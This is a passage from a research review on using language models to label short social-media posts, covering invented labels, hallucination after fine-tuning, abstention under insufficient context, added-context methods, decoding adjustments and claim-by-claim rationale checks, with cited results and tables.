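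The claim that students learn to invent topics for silent posts is an inference from how training works and from the medical summaries, and the film study is evidence that it will not always happen. A direct test would train one student on the teacher's records for the 10,000 posts and another on a copy in which people had replaced the 300 invented labels with "cannot determine", then compare the two on new silent posts. A third student, trained on the same number of invented labels scattered at random, would show how much the pattern of the invented labels matters. Researchers would also have to check the students' reasons against the posts.

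### Training on facts the student does not know

Labels that are true but unsupported by the text could do a different kind of harm. For example, a large teacher model may label a text about a choir "actor" because it recognizes a name. Even if the label is right about the person, a small student model that has never seen the name has to learn a new fact to reproduce it.

Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know makes it hallucinate more about facts it already knows. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this result and looked for the cause. They asked a model many factual questions under varying prompts and picked out those it always answered correctly and those it never did. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other facts it had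 known, counting a wrong answer to a question it had previously answered correctly as a hallucination.

The main results come from a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and two larger models showed the same trends. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while the model learned the question format, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. This drop did not occur when the training set contained only known facts.

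The team's remedy is called self-distillation, because the model acts as its own teacher. They trained the model on known facts for one pass through the data, froze a copy, and continued training on both kinds of fact with an additional penalty:

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × divergence from the frozen copy's probabilities

The penalty, which had a weight of λ = 1, discourages changes to the model's predictions that are not needed to learn the new answers. With the penalty, accuracy on the test facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without it. In a more realistic test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

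Self-distillation would probably not stop a student from learning invented labels, because it lets the student learn new material. If a silent post is labeled as being about work in the training set, the student can still learn that label. Another method in the paper updates only the attention layers. With this method, the model learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, while its accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93%. For labeling, this might keep the student from memorizing teachers' knowledge about particular people. The student could still learn to always name a topic, since that is closer to a format than to a fact.

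Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the drop occurs because fine-tuning, which rewards an answer to every question, might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows. They trained models to place fictional cities in real countries, giving some cities realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others random codes. If a general habit of answering caused the drop, both kinds of name should reduce accuracy equally. After training on a million new facts, realistic names reduced accuracy on real cities by 39 points, while codes reduced it by no more than 4. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece apparently interferes with what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

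In the team's mathematical account, the effect of a new fact on an old one is a product:

change in an answer's score = learning rate × answer term × overlap between the two names

The answer term reflects how strongly the new fact favors that answer, and the overlap measures how similarly the model represents the two names internally. A code overlaps very little with "Milan", so even a million codes do little damage. The account also predicts the order of two intermediate cases, in which the team replaced one or two parts of each realistic name with parts of a code.

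This is good evidence that a habit of answering is not the main cause of these errors. It is weaker evidence about texts that don't contain the answer, because the model could once answer all the test questions correctly. A habit of answering would do most of its harm on questions that a model should decline.

Work on images points to a related risk with detailed explanations. *RLHF-V* (2023) fine-tuned an image model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, which recognized small details better than the image model did. The fine-tuned model then mentioned about 1.8 times as many objects, but its hallucination rate also rose significantly. The paper draws on an earlier suggestion that training a model on data far beyond its abilities is "essentially teaching the model to hallucinate". A rationale can have the same effect if it relies on background knowledge that the teacher model has and the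 student lacks.

### Wrong conclusions from mostly correct labels

Invented labels can also distort research when a social scientist analyzes the dataset directly, without training a student. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 posts were written on phones and 5,000 on computers, and 10% of each group are really about work. Suppose also that phone posts are shorter, and that five sixths of the silent posts come from phones. If the teacher invents the label "work" for 300 silent posts, about 250 of them will be phone posts. The dataset will then show about 750 phone posts about work (15%) and 550 computer posts (11%). This gap is about six standard errors, so a statistical test would find a very clear difference where none exists, even though 97% of the labels are correct.

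Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labeling tasks from published social science datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts per task. They drew up 2,361 hypotheses a researcher might test, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels. They counted the conclusion from the model labels as wrong if the results differed in whether the effect was significant or in its direction.

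Their overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect:

risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

| Source of labels | False positives (%) | Missed effects (%) | Reversed effects (%) | Overall risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
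| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The risk was between 31% and 50% for every model, so by this measure the smallest models were hardly better than random labels. Random labels produce few false positives, because their errors are unrelated to the groups being compared. But a model's errors can differ between groups, as in the phone example, and then they create false effects. Even when a model's labels showed a real effect in the right direction, the estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average.

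High accuracy did not prevent this. On one task, a model with a weighted F1 score of 96% still had a risk of 16%, and on another, a model with a score of 93% had a risk of 50%. The risk also varied by task, from about 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on political ideology. Results close to the usual significance threshold were the least reliable. Some disagreement there is unavoidable, since a tiny change in the labels can move a result across the threshold.

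These figures cover labeling errors of every kind. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed and did not report silent texts separately, so it is unknown how many of the wrong conclusions came from invented labels. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters in the Llama family reduced the risk by only 5 points.

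The team also tried 21 ways of adding human labels. When they used 100 human labels and none of the model's, they got false positives in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections for the model's errors reduced false positives to the intended level, but sometimes raised the share of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. For texts that don't contain the answer, human labels protect against false positives only if the coders can also answer "cannot determine".

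## Trials of added context: retrieval, entity linking and text expansion

Longer phone records did little to stop models from inventing reasons for a student's bad day, partly because the records contained little about the question asked. A researcher labeling short posts has more choice over what context to add. With retrieval, software searches the web or a document collection and adds the best matches to the prompt. With entity linking, a program finds the names in a post, matches each to an encyclopedia entry and adds the entry's first lines. With text expansion, a language model writes a longer version of the post or a paragraph of background.

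| Method | Source of the new information | What anchors it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Documents written by other people | The document's wording, which a reader can check, though it may concern a different event |
| Entity linking | An encyclopedia entry | The entry, provided the program matched the right one |
| Text expansion | The model's training | Nothing outside the model |

Retrieval, entity linking and text expansion do little for a post such as "Well, that went great. Again." A search for those words would find posts about other people's bad experiences, and an entity linker would find no name to link. A model writing a longer version might well invent a meeting, which the labeling model would then treat as evidence. All three methods have more information to use when a post contains names or unfamiliar terms.

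### Relevant but insufficient

A document can be on the right subject and still lack the answer to a question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient for a question if the information in it provides a plausible answer. A plausible answer only has to be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so a rater can judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer.

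Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory housed the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is highly relevant but insufficient. Small gaps also make context insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. If we treat the codebook's question as the question and the post as the context, a sparse text is insufficient context in this sense.

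Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a prompt with one worked example and had it judge whether the context was sufficient to answer each question. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then used the human labels to group five models' answers to the same questions. The models are all old now.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context (%) | Wrong, insufficient context (%) | Abstained, insufficient context (%) | Correct, insufficient context (%) |
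|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 61.5 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 19.2 | 73.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 9.6 |

Only 52 of the questions had insufficient context, so each answer accounts for about two percentage points. Every model abstained more often than it answered wrongly, a milder result than the paper's summary suggests. On three larger benchmarks, however, Joren and colleagues found that models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several steps.

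On those benchmarks, leading models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers came from memory, and others were probably lucky guesses on questions with few possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. A model can guess in the same way when a labeling prompt offers four topics. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) withholds the evidence in one of its conditions, but does not treat a verdict there as a clear error because models may know the answer anyway. In annotation, a verdict without evidence would be an error, for the same reason that "actor" is the wrong label for the text about the choir.

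### Whether a poor document is worse than none

Joren and colleagues report that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. They suggest that any added context may increase a model's confidence. But these figures cover all questions, including those that the retrieved text answered. They appear to come from FreshQA, a dataset in which people chose the source pages and 77.4% of questions had sufficient context. Much of the drop may therefore have occurred because the retrieved text supplied the answers.

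The figure for Gemma is better evidence of harm. Rashtchian and Juan report that it answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first figure seems to cover all questions and the second only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. A difference in difficulty can't explain the whole rise, though. Of the three benchmarks, FreshQA had the smallest share of questions with insufficient context, at 22.6%. Even if all of Gemma's wrong answers without context had been to those questions, its error rate on them would have been only about 45% (10.2/0.226).

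More recent models still have trouble with partial evidence. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) includes a test on legal questions in which the supplied statutes are incomplete and abstaining is the only correct response. One model that rarely abstained when it had all the statutes abstained on 54.38% of these questions.

Joren and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the answering model's stated confidence and a sufficiency rating, then withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. They compared this with using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. Adding the sufficiency rating raised the proportion of correct answers by more than 10% for Gemma on one benchmark when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. On another benchmark, the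 rating did not improve Gemma's results. The paper summarizes the gains for Gemini, GPT and Gemma as 2% to 10%.

They had rejected the simpler rule of abstaining whenever the context is insufficient, because it would discard many correct answers. But that rule works better for labels that should record what a text contains, because a filter that predicts errors would keep the label "actor" if it is probably true, even if the text doesn't support it.

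Training a model to abstain did not work in this study. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, including 400 that lacked sufficient context and were paired with the answer "I don't know". On one benchmark, its abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Li and Gu later succeeded with a single payphone problem, which suggests that the training method may have been at fault, rather than the idea of training a model to abstain.

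### Sufficient but false

The test by Setiawan that used a separate "answer or abstain" field also varied the quality of the evidence. Each prompt contained a question and five passages, in one of four conditions:

- **Supportive:** all five slots held passages with the answer, repeated where necessary.
- **Degraded:** three slots held such passages, and two held near misses, which the search had ranked highly but which lacked the answer.
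- **Missing:** all five passages were near misses.
- **Misleading:** four passages were near misses, and in the fifth, software had replaced the right answer with a wrong one of the same kind.

For example, when the question was who sang a certain song, the altered passage named Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Every condition used the same questions, so the differences between conditions can't be due to some having harder questions.

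Near misses did little harm when the answer was also present. Without an instruction to abstain, the three models answered almost exactly as many questions in the degraded condition as in the supportive one, and about as accurately. The next table shows how often they answered when the prompt included that instruction. Answering a question from Natural Questions mostly takes one fact, while answering one from HotpotQA takes several.

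| Model | Natural Questions, missing (%) | Natural Questions, misleading (%) | HotpotQA, missing (%) | HotpotQA, misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0 | 43.1 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 74.3 | 0.9 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 71.3 | 0.0 | 19.4 |

So irrelevant documents do not always lead to guessing, even in small models. The instruction was to abstain if the context lacked enough information. It failed in the misleading condition because the altered passage had enough information in Joren and colleagues' sense, though it was false. Search does not screen out such passages either, since it ranks them by topic rather than truth. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first lowered the average answer rate by only about four points, to 37.8%. Setiawan tentatively suggests that rates were lower on HotpotQA because changing one fact often breaks its connection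 to the others, which a model may notice.

A system can catch a false passage only by comparing it with something else. Setiawan had the models answer again without the passage and abstain if the two answers conflicted. This cut the share of questions answered to 13.3% in the misleading condition, but also to 33.4% in the supportive condition, less than half the share with the instruction alone. In annotation, this check would also reject correct labels. If a story is about a plumber called Sheryl Crow, a model that answers "singer" without the story would abstain instead of answering "plumber".

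True documents about something else are probably a bigger risk for a labeling project than planted falsehoods. A search for the example post might return a report of a second failed rocket launch on the same day. The report would not contradict the post, and together they would seem to make the post's target and topic clear. Telling the model to abstain when information is insufficient would probably not prevent this error, though Setiawan did not test such a case.

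### The wrong "trump"

Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, used 21,480 posts from the Twitter accounts of known hate groups to compare context added by entity linking with context written by a language model. For one post about a report that "trump" had sought visas for at least 1,100 foreign workers, the entity linker added Wikipedia's explanation of a trump as a playing card that outranks others.

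The linker has trouble with uncapitalized names, which are common in posts, and it found nothing to link in 55% of this collection. In a sample of 100 posts, it made 79 links, 18 of them wrong, and missed 28 names. The passage about playing cards is accurate, so checking its facts would not reveal the error.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the whole post, identified Donald Trump and explained the visa program. Brook and Markov had prompted it for factual background without mentioning hate speech. The background averaged 78 tokens, compared with 17 for a post. They then trained a small classifier on the posts with different kinds of context. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

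| Added context | Hateful or not | Type of implicit hate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia entries, appended to the post | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Data from ConceptNet, a database of general concepts, encoded separately | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Gemini's background, appended to the post | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Gemini's background, encoded separately | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Gemini's rewrite of the post to include the background | 0.71 | 0.49 |

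The best version scored three points higher than using no context, but only one point higher than using ConceptNet. Rewriting the post gave worse results than leaving it unchanged, which is a good reason to keep the original text separate from any additions. On a second dataset, of misogynous memes, the best version scored six points higher than using no context, but asking Gemini directly for a label did slightly better than the best version.

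Gemini's background also introduced errors. With it, the classifier mislabelled 345 posts that it had labelled correctly without context, missing 158 hateful posts and flagging 187 harmless ones. These are about 8% of the test posts, but the score still rose, so the background must have corrected more errors than it introduced.

One of the missed posts was "Fight me, communists". Gemini had explained communism and suggested that the author was probably anti-communist. Brook and Markov think a long, neutral explanation can make a short hostile post look descriptive. One of the wrongly flagged posts warned that becoming a "groyper" ruins people's lives. Gemini correctly explained that groypers are a white nationalist movement, and the classifier then labeled the warning as hateful. The explanation was relevant, but the classifier apparently took this information about the post's subject as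 evidence about its author.

Brook and Markov measured only how the background affected the classifier, not whether the background was accurate. The background also wasn't always neutral. For a post calling for the killing of Christians, Gemini's background included the statement that many definitions treat such calls as hate speech. This almost stated the label, but the classifier still failed to identify the post as hate speech.

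### Background only for the posts that need it

If background can do harm, one option is to add it only to posts that can't be understood without it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes FAID, a system that first sorts posts into three groups. A small, fast classifier labels "shallow" posts, whose meaning is clear from their words. For "targeted" posts, which allude to a person, group or event, a large language model writes an explanation, and a small classifier reads it along with the post. For "context-dependent" posts, the large model infers the missing situation by following a list of rules the system has revised through trial and error. FAID retrieves no documents, so all the background comes from the large model.

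Of the 12 systems compared, FAID had the highest accuracy on all four test datasets (two English and two Chinese), though other systems had better F1 scores on two of them. It used about 0.7 calls to a large model per post, while its closest competitor on most datasets used 2.47. On one English dataset, this cut the average time per post from 6.4 to 1.8 seconds.

When Wang and colleagues applied the context-inferring method to shallow posts, accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, for example from 81.6% to 88.8%, and fell on the fourth from 89.8% to 76.3%. The method also replaces a small classifier with a much larger model, which alone could explain the gains. These results do not show that shallow posts are better off without background, so the main reason to leave it out is to save computation.

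Sorting the posts also requires judgment. Three experienced content moderators, chosen for their accuracy in a trial, agreed only fairly well on which group each post belonged to (Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

FAID lists "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities" among its failures. The supposedly correct label is "hate", because the sentence can allude to the persecution of minorities, but FAID assumed a harmless situation. Without knowing who wrote the sentence and to whom, a reader can't tell whether it is a threat or holiday advertising. A model that infers either setting has invented it. Scoring such guesses against a fixed label rewards the model for making the same guess as the annotators.

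### Turning headlines into paragraphs

Text expansion is most tempting for topic modeling, which finds themes in a collection of texts from the words that occur together. Headlines and question titles have too few words for this. In *Enhancing Short-Text Topic Modeling with LLM-Driven Context Expansion and Prefix-Tuned VAEs*, Akash and Chang (2024) used Llama 2 to expand texts averaging four to six words, not counting common words, into detailed paragraphs.

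One of their examples is the headline "No tsunami but FIFA's corruption storm rages on". Llama 2's version added money laundering, arrests and vote-buying over the 2022 World Cup. The version from T5, an older model, described "a tsunami of scandals" engulfing FIFA, although the headline says there was no tsunami. Both versions mention soccer, which is enough to put the headline under "sports", but neither would be a safe source for a rationale.

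Expansion made the topics more coherent, meaning that the top words in each topic were more closely related. With LDA, a standard topic model, coherence on news headlines rose from 0.399 to 0.523. Akash and Chang also tested whether the topics assigned to a text could predict its known category. On the headlines, accuracy with LDA rose from 24.7% to 69.5%. But on titles of programming questions, accuracy with CTM, another topic model, fell from 81.4% to 65.6% with 50 topics, even though coherence improved. Akash and Chang attribute such losses to Llama 2 drifting from technical subjects towards general ones.

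In their system, a small language model reads only the original short text, because the expanded text may introduce new topics or leave out original ones. In their example, a sentence about solar and wind power became a paragraph that also covered hydroelectric power, geothermal energy and biomass. The model learns to assign topics from which a second component can predict the words of the expanded version. Once trained, the system needs no expansion to process a new text.

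This prevents a stray detail in one paragraph from directly changing that text's topics. It protects less against recurring inventions, because the system still learns to predict the expanded paragraphs. If Llama 2 usually added a meeting to posts like "Well, that went great. Again.", the system would probably learn to associate such posts with work.

### What no search can find

Even accurate background can distort a label meant to record the author's view. Nguyen and Kim's *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) tested eight older models on judging whether tweets supported or opposed a target, such as a politician or face masks. Adding a Wikipedia excerpt about the target lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 12.6 percentage points. F1 fell in 20 of the 24, by up to 15.7 points. Web search results lowered F1 by up to 18.3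 points, and Wikipedia text that the researchers had deliberately slanted lowered it by up to 27.9.

The models tended to adopt the stance of the added text. Nguyen and Kim also tried prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the models to use the information without adopting its stance, but performance still fell in most cases. An article about face masks can explain what a mask mandate is, but it doesn't show what a particular person thought of one.

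Whether added context is legitimate therefore depends on what the label is meant to record.

| What the label records | Example | Use of added context |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | The industry of an employer named in a survey answer | Can supply the answer, if the document is about the same employer |
| The meaning of a name or term | Whether "trump" is a person or a card | Can settle it |
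| The author's opinion or mood | The sentiment of a post about groypers | Can explain the words, but the opinion has to come from the post |
| Something the author left unnamed | What "that" refers to in the example post | Helps only if it is tied to the same author and occasion |
| What the text itself mentions | Whether a post states its author's occupation | Makes the label invalid if it adds the missing fact |

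The source of the context matters most in the fourth row. An earlier post about a cancelled train is good evidence of what "that" refers to if the same person wrote it. A news report about cancelled trains in the same city would show only that trains were a possible cause. The surrounding conversation can also change the correct label. Brook and Markov cite an earlier experiment in which annotators judged 10% of posts abusive when they could see the conversation and 18% when they could not.

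Researchers who allow added context should save it with each record, separate from the post, and have the model specify in its rationale which of the two it relied on. Otherwise, a student model will learn to label a five-word post "transport" without the earlier message that justified the label.

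## Trials of decoding methods, checks and filters

Researchers can also try to reduce invented content without adding background documents to the post. They can adjust how the model picks its words, check the reason it has written, or filter the records before anyone trains a student model on them. Most trials of these methods used questions about passages, arithmetic problems or fact-checking, and several of the methods would behave quite differently on a post that doesn't state its topic.

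### Amplifying the effect of the text

With a method called context-aware decoding, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, changed the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before software turns them into probabilities. At each step the model runs twice, once with the source text in the prompt and once without it, and the software combines the results:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the text − a × score without the text

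The score without the text reflects the model's prior, so subtracting it gives more weight to what the text contributed. The number a sets the strength of the subtraction, and a = 0 gives ordinary output.

Suppose a model has to choose between the topics "work" and "transport", with made-up scores and a = 1.

| Prompt | "Work" | "Transport" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No post | 2.0 | 1.0 | Work |
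| "Third cancelled train this week" | 2.0 | 1.8 | Work |
| The same post, adjusted | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 | Transport |
| "Well, that went great. Again." | 2.0 | 1.0 | Work |
| The same post, adjusted | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 | Work |

The post about the train raised the score of "transport" by 0.8, which was not enough to outweigh the prior. The adjustment doubles that rise, so the model answers "transport". The other post didn't change either score, so the adjustment has no effect. Whatever the value of a, (1 + a) times a score minus a times the same score is the score itself, as Shi and colleagues note in a footnote. The model still answers "work", with a probability of 73%.

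Adding "cannot determine" to the list would not help if its score is also the same with and without the post. The subtraction could even count against abstaining, because a prompt that asks for a post's topic without including the post may well make "cannot determine" more likely than the full prompt does.

The method is designed to make a model follow a text that contradicts what the model learned in training, and it worked in tests on models that are now very old. When researchers replaced the answer in a passage with another name, the method raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy on questions about the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised an automatic score for the factual consistency of the same model's news summaries from 76.8 to 87.8.

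Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, repeated the test on six newer models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' memory but lost 2.1 points on ordinary passages, where it spoiled 7.1% of the answers that the models otherwise got right. When a passage gave 1960 as a year in which the US hockey team won the Olympics, Llama 3.1 8B normally answered "1960" but answered "not provided" with context-aware decoding. The answer 1960 was already likely without the passage, so the passage hardly raised its score, and the method favored words that were unlikely without the passage. It could likewise steer a model away from a correct sentiment label that was already likely without the text.

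Real scores are also never exactly equal, and a text that adds nothing can still change a close decision. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give the example of a model asked when the United States normalized relations with China. It correctly answered 1 January 1979 from memory, but switched to 1978 after reading a passage that mentioned an announcement that year. Their remedy is to compare the model's probabilities with and without the passage at each step. If the two sets nearly agree and the model is confident without the passage, the software uses the answer from memory. This helps preserve correct answers to quiz questions, but it is the wrong fallback for annotation. A text about a famous actor's choir barely changes what the model expects the actor's occupation to be, so the software would probably choose "actor".

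### Adding abstention to the mix

Such an adjustment can improve abstention only if one of the prompts tells the model to abstain when necessary. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tests a model on questions whose answers are in its memory, in the supplied passage, in both or in neither. Abstaining is right only in the last case, which makes up a quarter of the test. The paper's method runs three prompts in parallel: the question alone, the question with the passage, and the question with the passage and an instruction to abstain if necessary. It combines the three sets of scores and gives the abstention prompt more weight when the model is unsure under both of the others. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B on one dataset.

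| Method | Answering | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Question with passage | 57.3 | 2.2 |
| Context-aware decoding | 55.3 | 2.1 |
| Question with passage and abstention instruction | 60.2 | 52.1 |
| Mixture of three prompts | 72.1 | 55.5 |

Nearly all the improvement in abstaining came from the instruction, which anyone can add to a prompt. The mixture mainly recovered answers that the instruction had suppressed. Kim and colleagues count an answer from memory as correct when the passage is irrelevant, so a system that does well on their test could still give the label "actor" to the text about the choir.

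Lee and colleagues contrast the full prompt with two altered versions. One keeps the passage but replaces the instruction with its opposite, telling the model to use its own knowledge and ignore the passage. The other keeps the instruction but swaps in a passage from another question. Each difference gets its own strength:

adjusted score = score + 1.0 × (score − score with opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (score − score with other passage)

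This gained 7.2 points on passages that contradicted the models' memory and 0.8 points on ordinary ones. It turned 3.7% of correct answers on ordinary passages into wrong ones, instead of 7.1%. The team also tested it on passages that lacked the answer, with an instruction to reply "unknown" when this happened. The opposite instruction doesn't include this rule, so the first difference favors "unknown". The share of "unknown" replies rose from 44.1% to 50.0%, and it increased for all six models.

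The six-point gain is modest for a method that takes about three times as long to run, and half of the replies were still something other than "unknown". All the passages in that test lacked the answer, so it didn't measure whether the method also leads to more "unknown" replies when the passage does contain the answer. These methods also need the scores of individual tokens, which Tao and Agrawal could not get from the commercial models they tested. A researcher who labels posts through a company's interface will often have to rely on the instruction alone.

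### Contrasting labels instead of texts

An earlier method, *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), applies a contrast to the rationale itself, aiming to make a teacher model's rationales justify its answers. *SCOTT* reports that in a sample of 100 rationales GPT-3 had written for yes-or-no questions, 42% offered no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. The paper's own teacher model, GPT-NeoX, wrote that the back is not a fruit when asked to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries.

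Their remedy runs the teacher twice, once with the right answer in the prompt and once with a wrong answer or none. It then picks the token with the highest value of

log P(token | right answer) + log [P(token | right answer) / P(token | wrong answer)]

The second term raises the score of words that fit only the right answer. With a wrong answer as the contrast, the strawberry rationale included the fact that the spine supports the body. Human judges rated 100 rationales per method. The share with new information rose from 65% to 82%, and the share that supported the answer rose from 48% to 63%, although the judges agreed only weakly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.26).

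New information helps when a question depends on common knowledge that it does not state. In annotation, it is often unwanted, and the contrast would promote it. Suppose a teacher model has labeled "Well, that went great. Again." as "work" and is about to pick the key word of its reason. One candidate is "Again", quoted from the text, with a probability of 0.30 whatever the label. Another is "meeting", which is not in the text, with a probability of 0.20 if the label is "work" and 0.02 if it is "sport". Ordinary decoding picks "Again". The SCOTT rule multiplies each probability by the ratio between its values under the two labels, so "Again" keeps its score of 0.30, because its ratio is 1, while "meeting" scores 0.20 × 10 = 2.0 and is chosen.

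For annotation, the contrasting prompt should omit the post and keep the label. The probability of "again" would then rise sharply, because the word is unlikely in a reason written without the post, whereas "meeting" is about as likely with or without it. This amounts to context-aware decoding for the reason field, and it could keep reasons closer to the post's wording, but it would not correct the label "work".

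Wang and colleagues also trained student models to follow their own rationales. They had the teacher model justify a wrong answer, then taught the student to give that answer when given that rationale. The students' answers came to depend more on their rationales, and accuracy stayed about the same. For a short post, this makes the label and rationale more coherent, but a student that invents a meeting in its rationale will be even more likely to label the post "work".

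### Checking a reason claim by claim

Checks after generation work with any model. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A model splits the reason into separate claims.
2. For each claim, it copies the words of the source text that support it, and a program confirms that those words occur there.
3. A checker judges whether the text supports the claim. The checker may be a small model trained on entailment (whether someone who accepts the text should also accept the claim) or a general model acting as a judge.
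4. The software drops each claim that fails, or has a model rewrite the sentence without it.

The table applies this to the reason "The writer is frustrated after another failed meeting."

| Claim | Words offered as evidence | Does the text support it? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event went badly | "great", "Again" | Yes, if the checker recognizes sarcasm | Keep as an inference |
| The writer is frustrated | "great", "Again" | A fair inference | Keep as an inference |
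| It has happened before | "Again" | Yes | Keep |
| The event was a meeting | "that" | No | Drop |

The rewritten reason might be "'Great' followed by 'Again' suggests frustration at something that has gone wrong before." The labeling model should also choose the topic again, because "work" depended on the meeting. The new topic should be "cannot determine". If the software removes the meeting but keeps "work", it deletes the best clue that the topic was a guess.

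Each part of the procedure can fail on a text this short. A checker that reads the post literally will reject the correct inference, "went badly", because it contradicts "went great". Checking that quoted words appear in the source text is exact and takes little compute, and it would have caught the insults that OpenChat 3.5 wrongly attributed to a post. But the word "that" does appear in the example post, so it passes this check even though it doesn't indicate a meeting.

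*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure of how often words quoted from a text differ from those people would choose as evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled single sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that justified the label. On a small validation set, the best prompt's highlights had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.77 against people's highlights. About four in ten of the words the model highlighted were therefore not ones people had chosen. Those words were presumably all in the sentence, so a program that checks quotations against the text would have passed them. On sentences with grammatical errors, where the evidence is easier to locate, precision was 0.85 and recall 0.92. Some of the gap for reviews may reflect differences in how many neighboring words the model and people marked.

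### Model judges and usable inventions

The judge has the hardest task, and detectors already did little better than chance on the difficult summaries in FaithBench. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four open-weight models worked solutions to short arithmetic problems and asked them to judge whether the answer followed. Some solutions contained a made-up supporting fact, and others lacked a necessary step.

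| Judge | Flagged: intact solution (%) | Flagged: invented fact (%) | Flagged: missing step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 3.3 | 21.3 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0 | 29.3 | 4.7 |

Even the best judge missed about seven in ten inventions, probably in part because of the question it was asked. An answer can follow from a made-up fact, as "Work" follows from an invented failed meeting, and a reader can often fill in a missing step, so some of these verdicts are defensible. The result is a good reason not to ask a judge whether a rationale "makes sense". Checking whether the text supports each claim is a narrower and probably easier task.

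Madiraju's main experiment suggests that models are more likely to accept an invented fact when it can be used to produce an answer. Each question introduced a fact that was absent from the problem. One pair of questions was about the total in dollars, "given that" Jones was born in Ohio or "given that" Jones sold each item for $3. The model's response to the first version was that the problem had no financial information. With the price, it calculated $42 and raised no objection. Across the four models, the rate of such objections was 8 to 30 percentage points lower with a usable fact than with a useless one.

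The models were not told to reject facts that a question introduced, and going along with the person who asks is normal in conversation. But the pattern is worrying for annotation, where the inventions that matter are those that help to choose a label. A made-up meeting, for example, would settle a text's topic and be harder to notice than a made-up birthplace. The models sometimes attributed an invented premise to the source by writing "The passage states". A program that searches the source for the quoted words would catch this.

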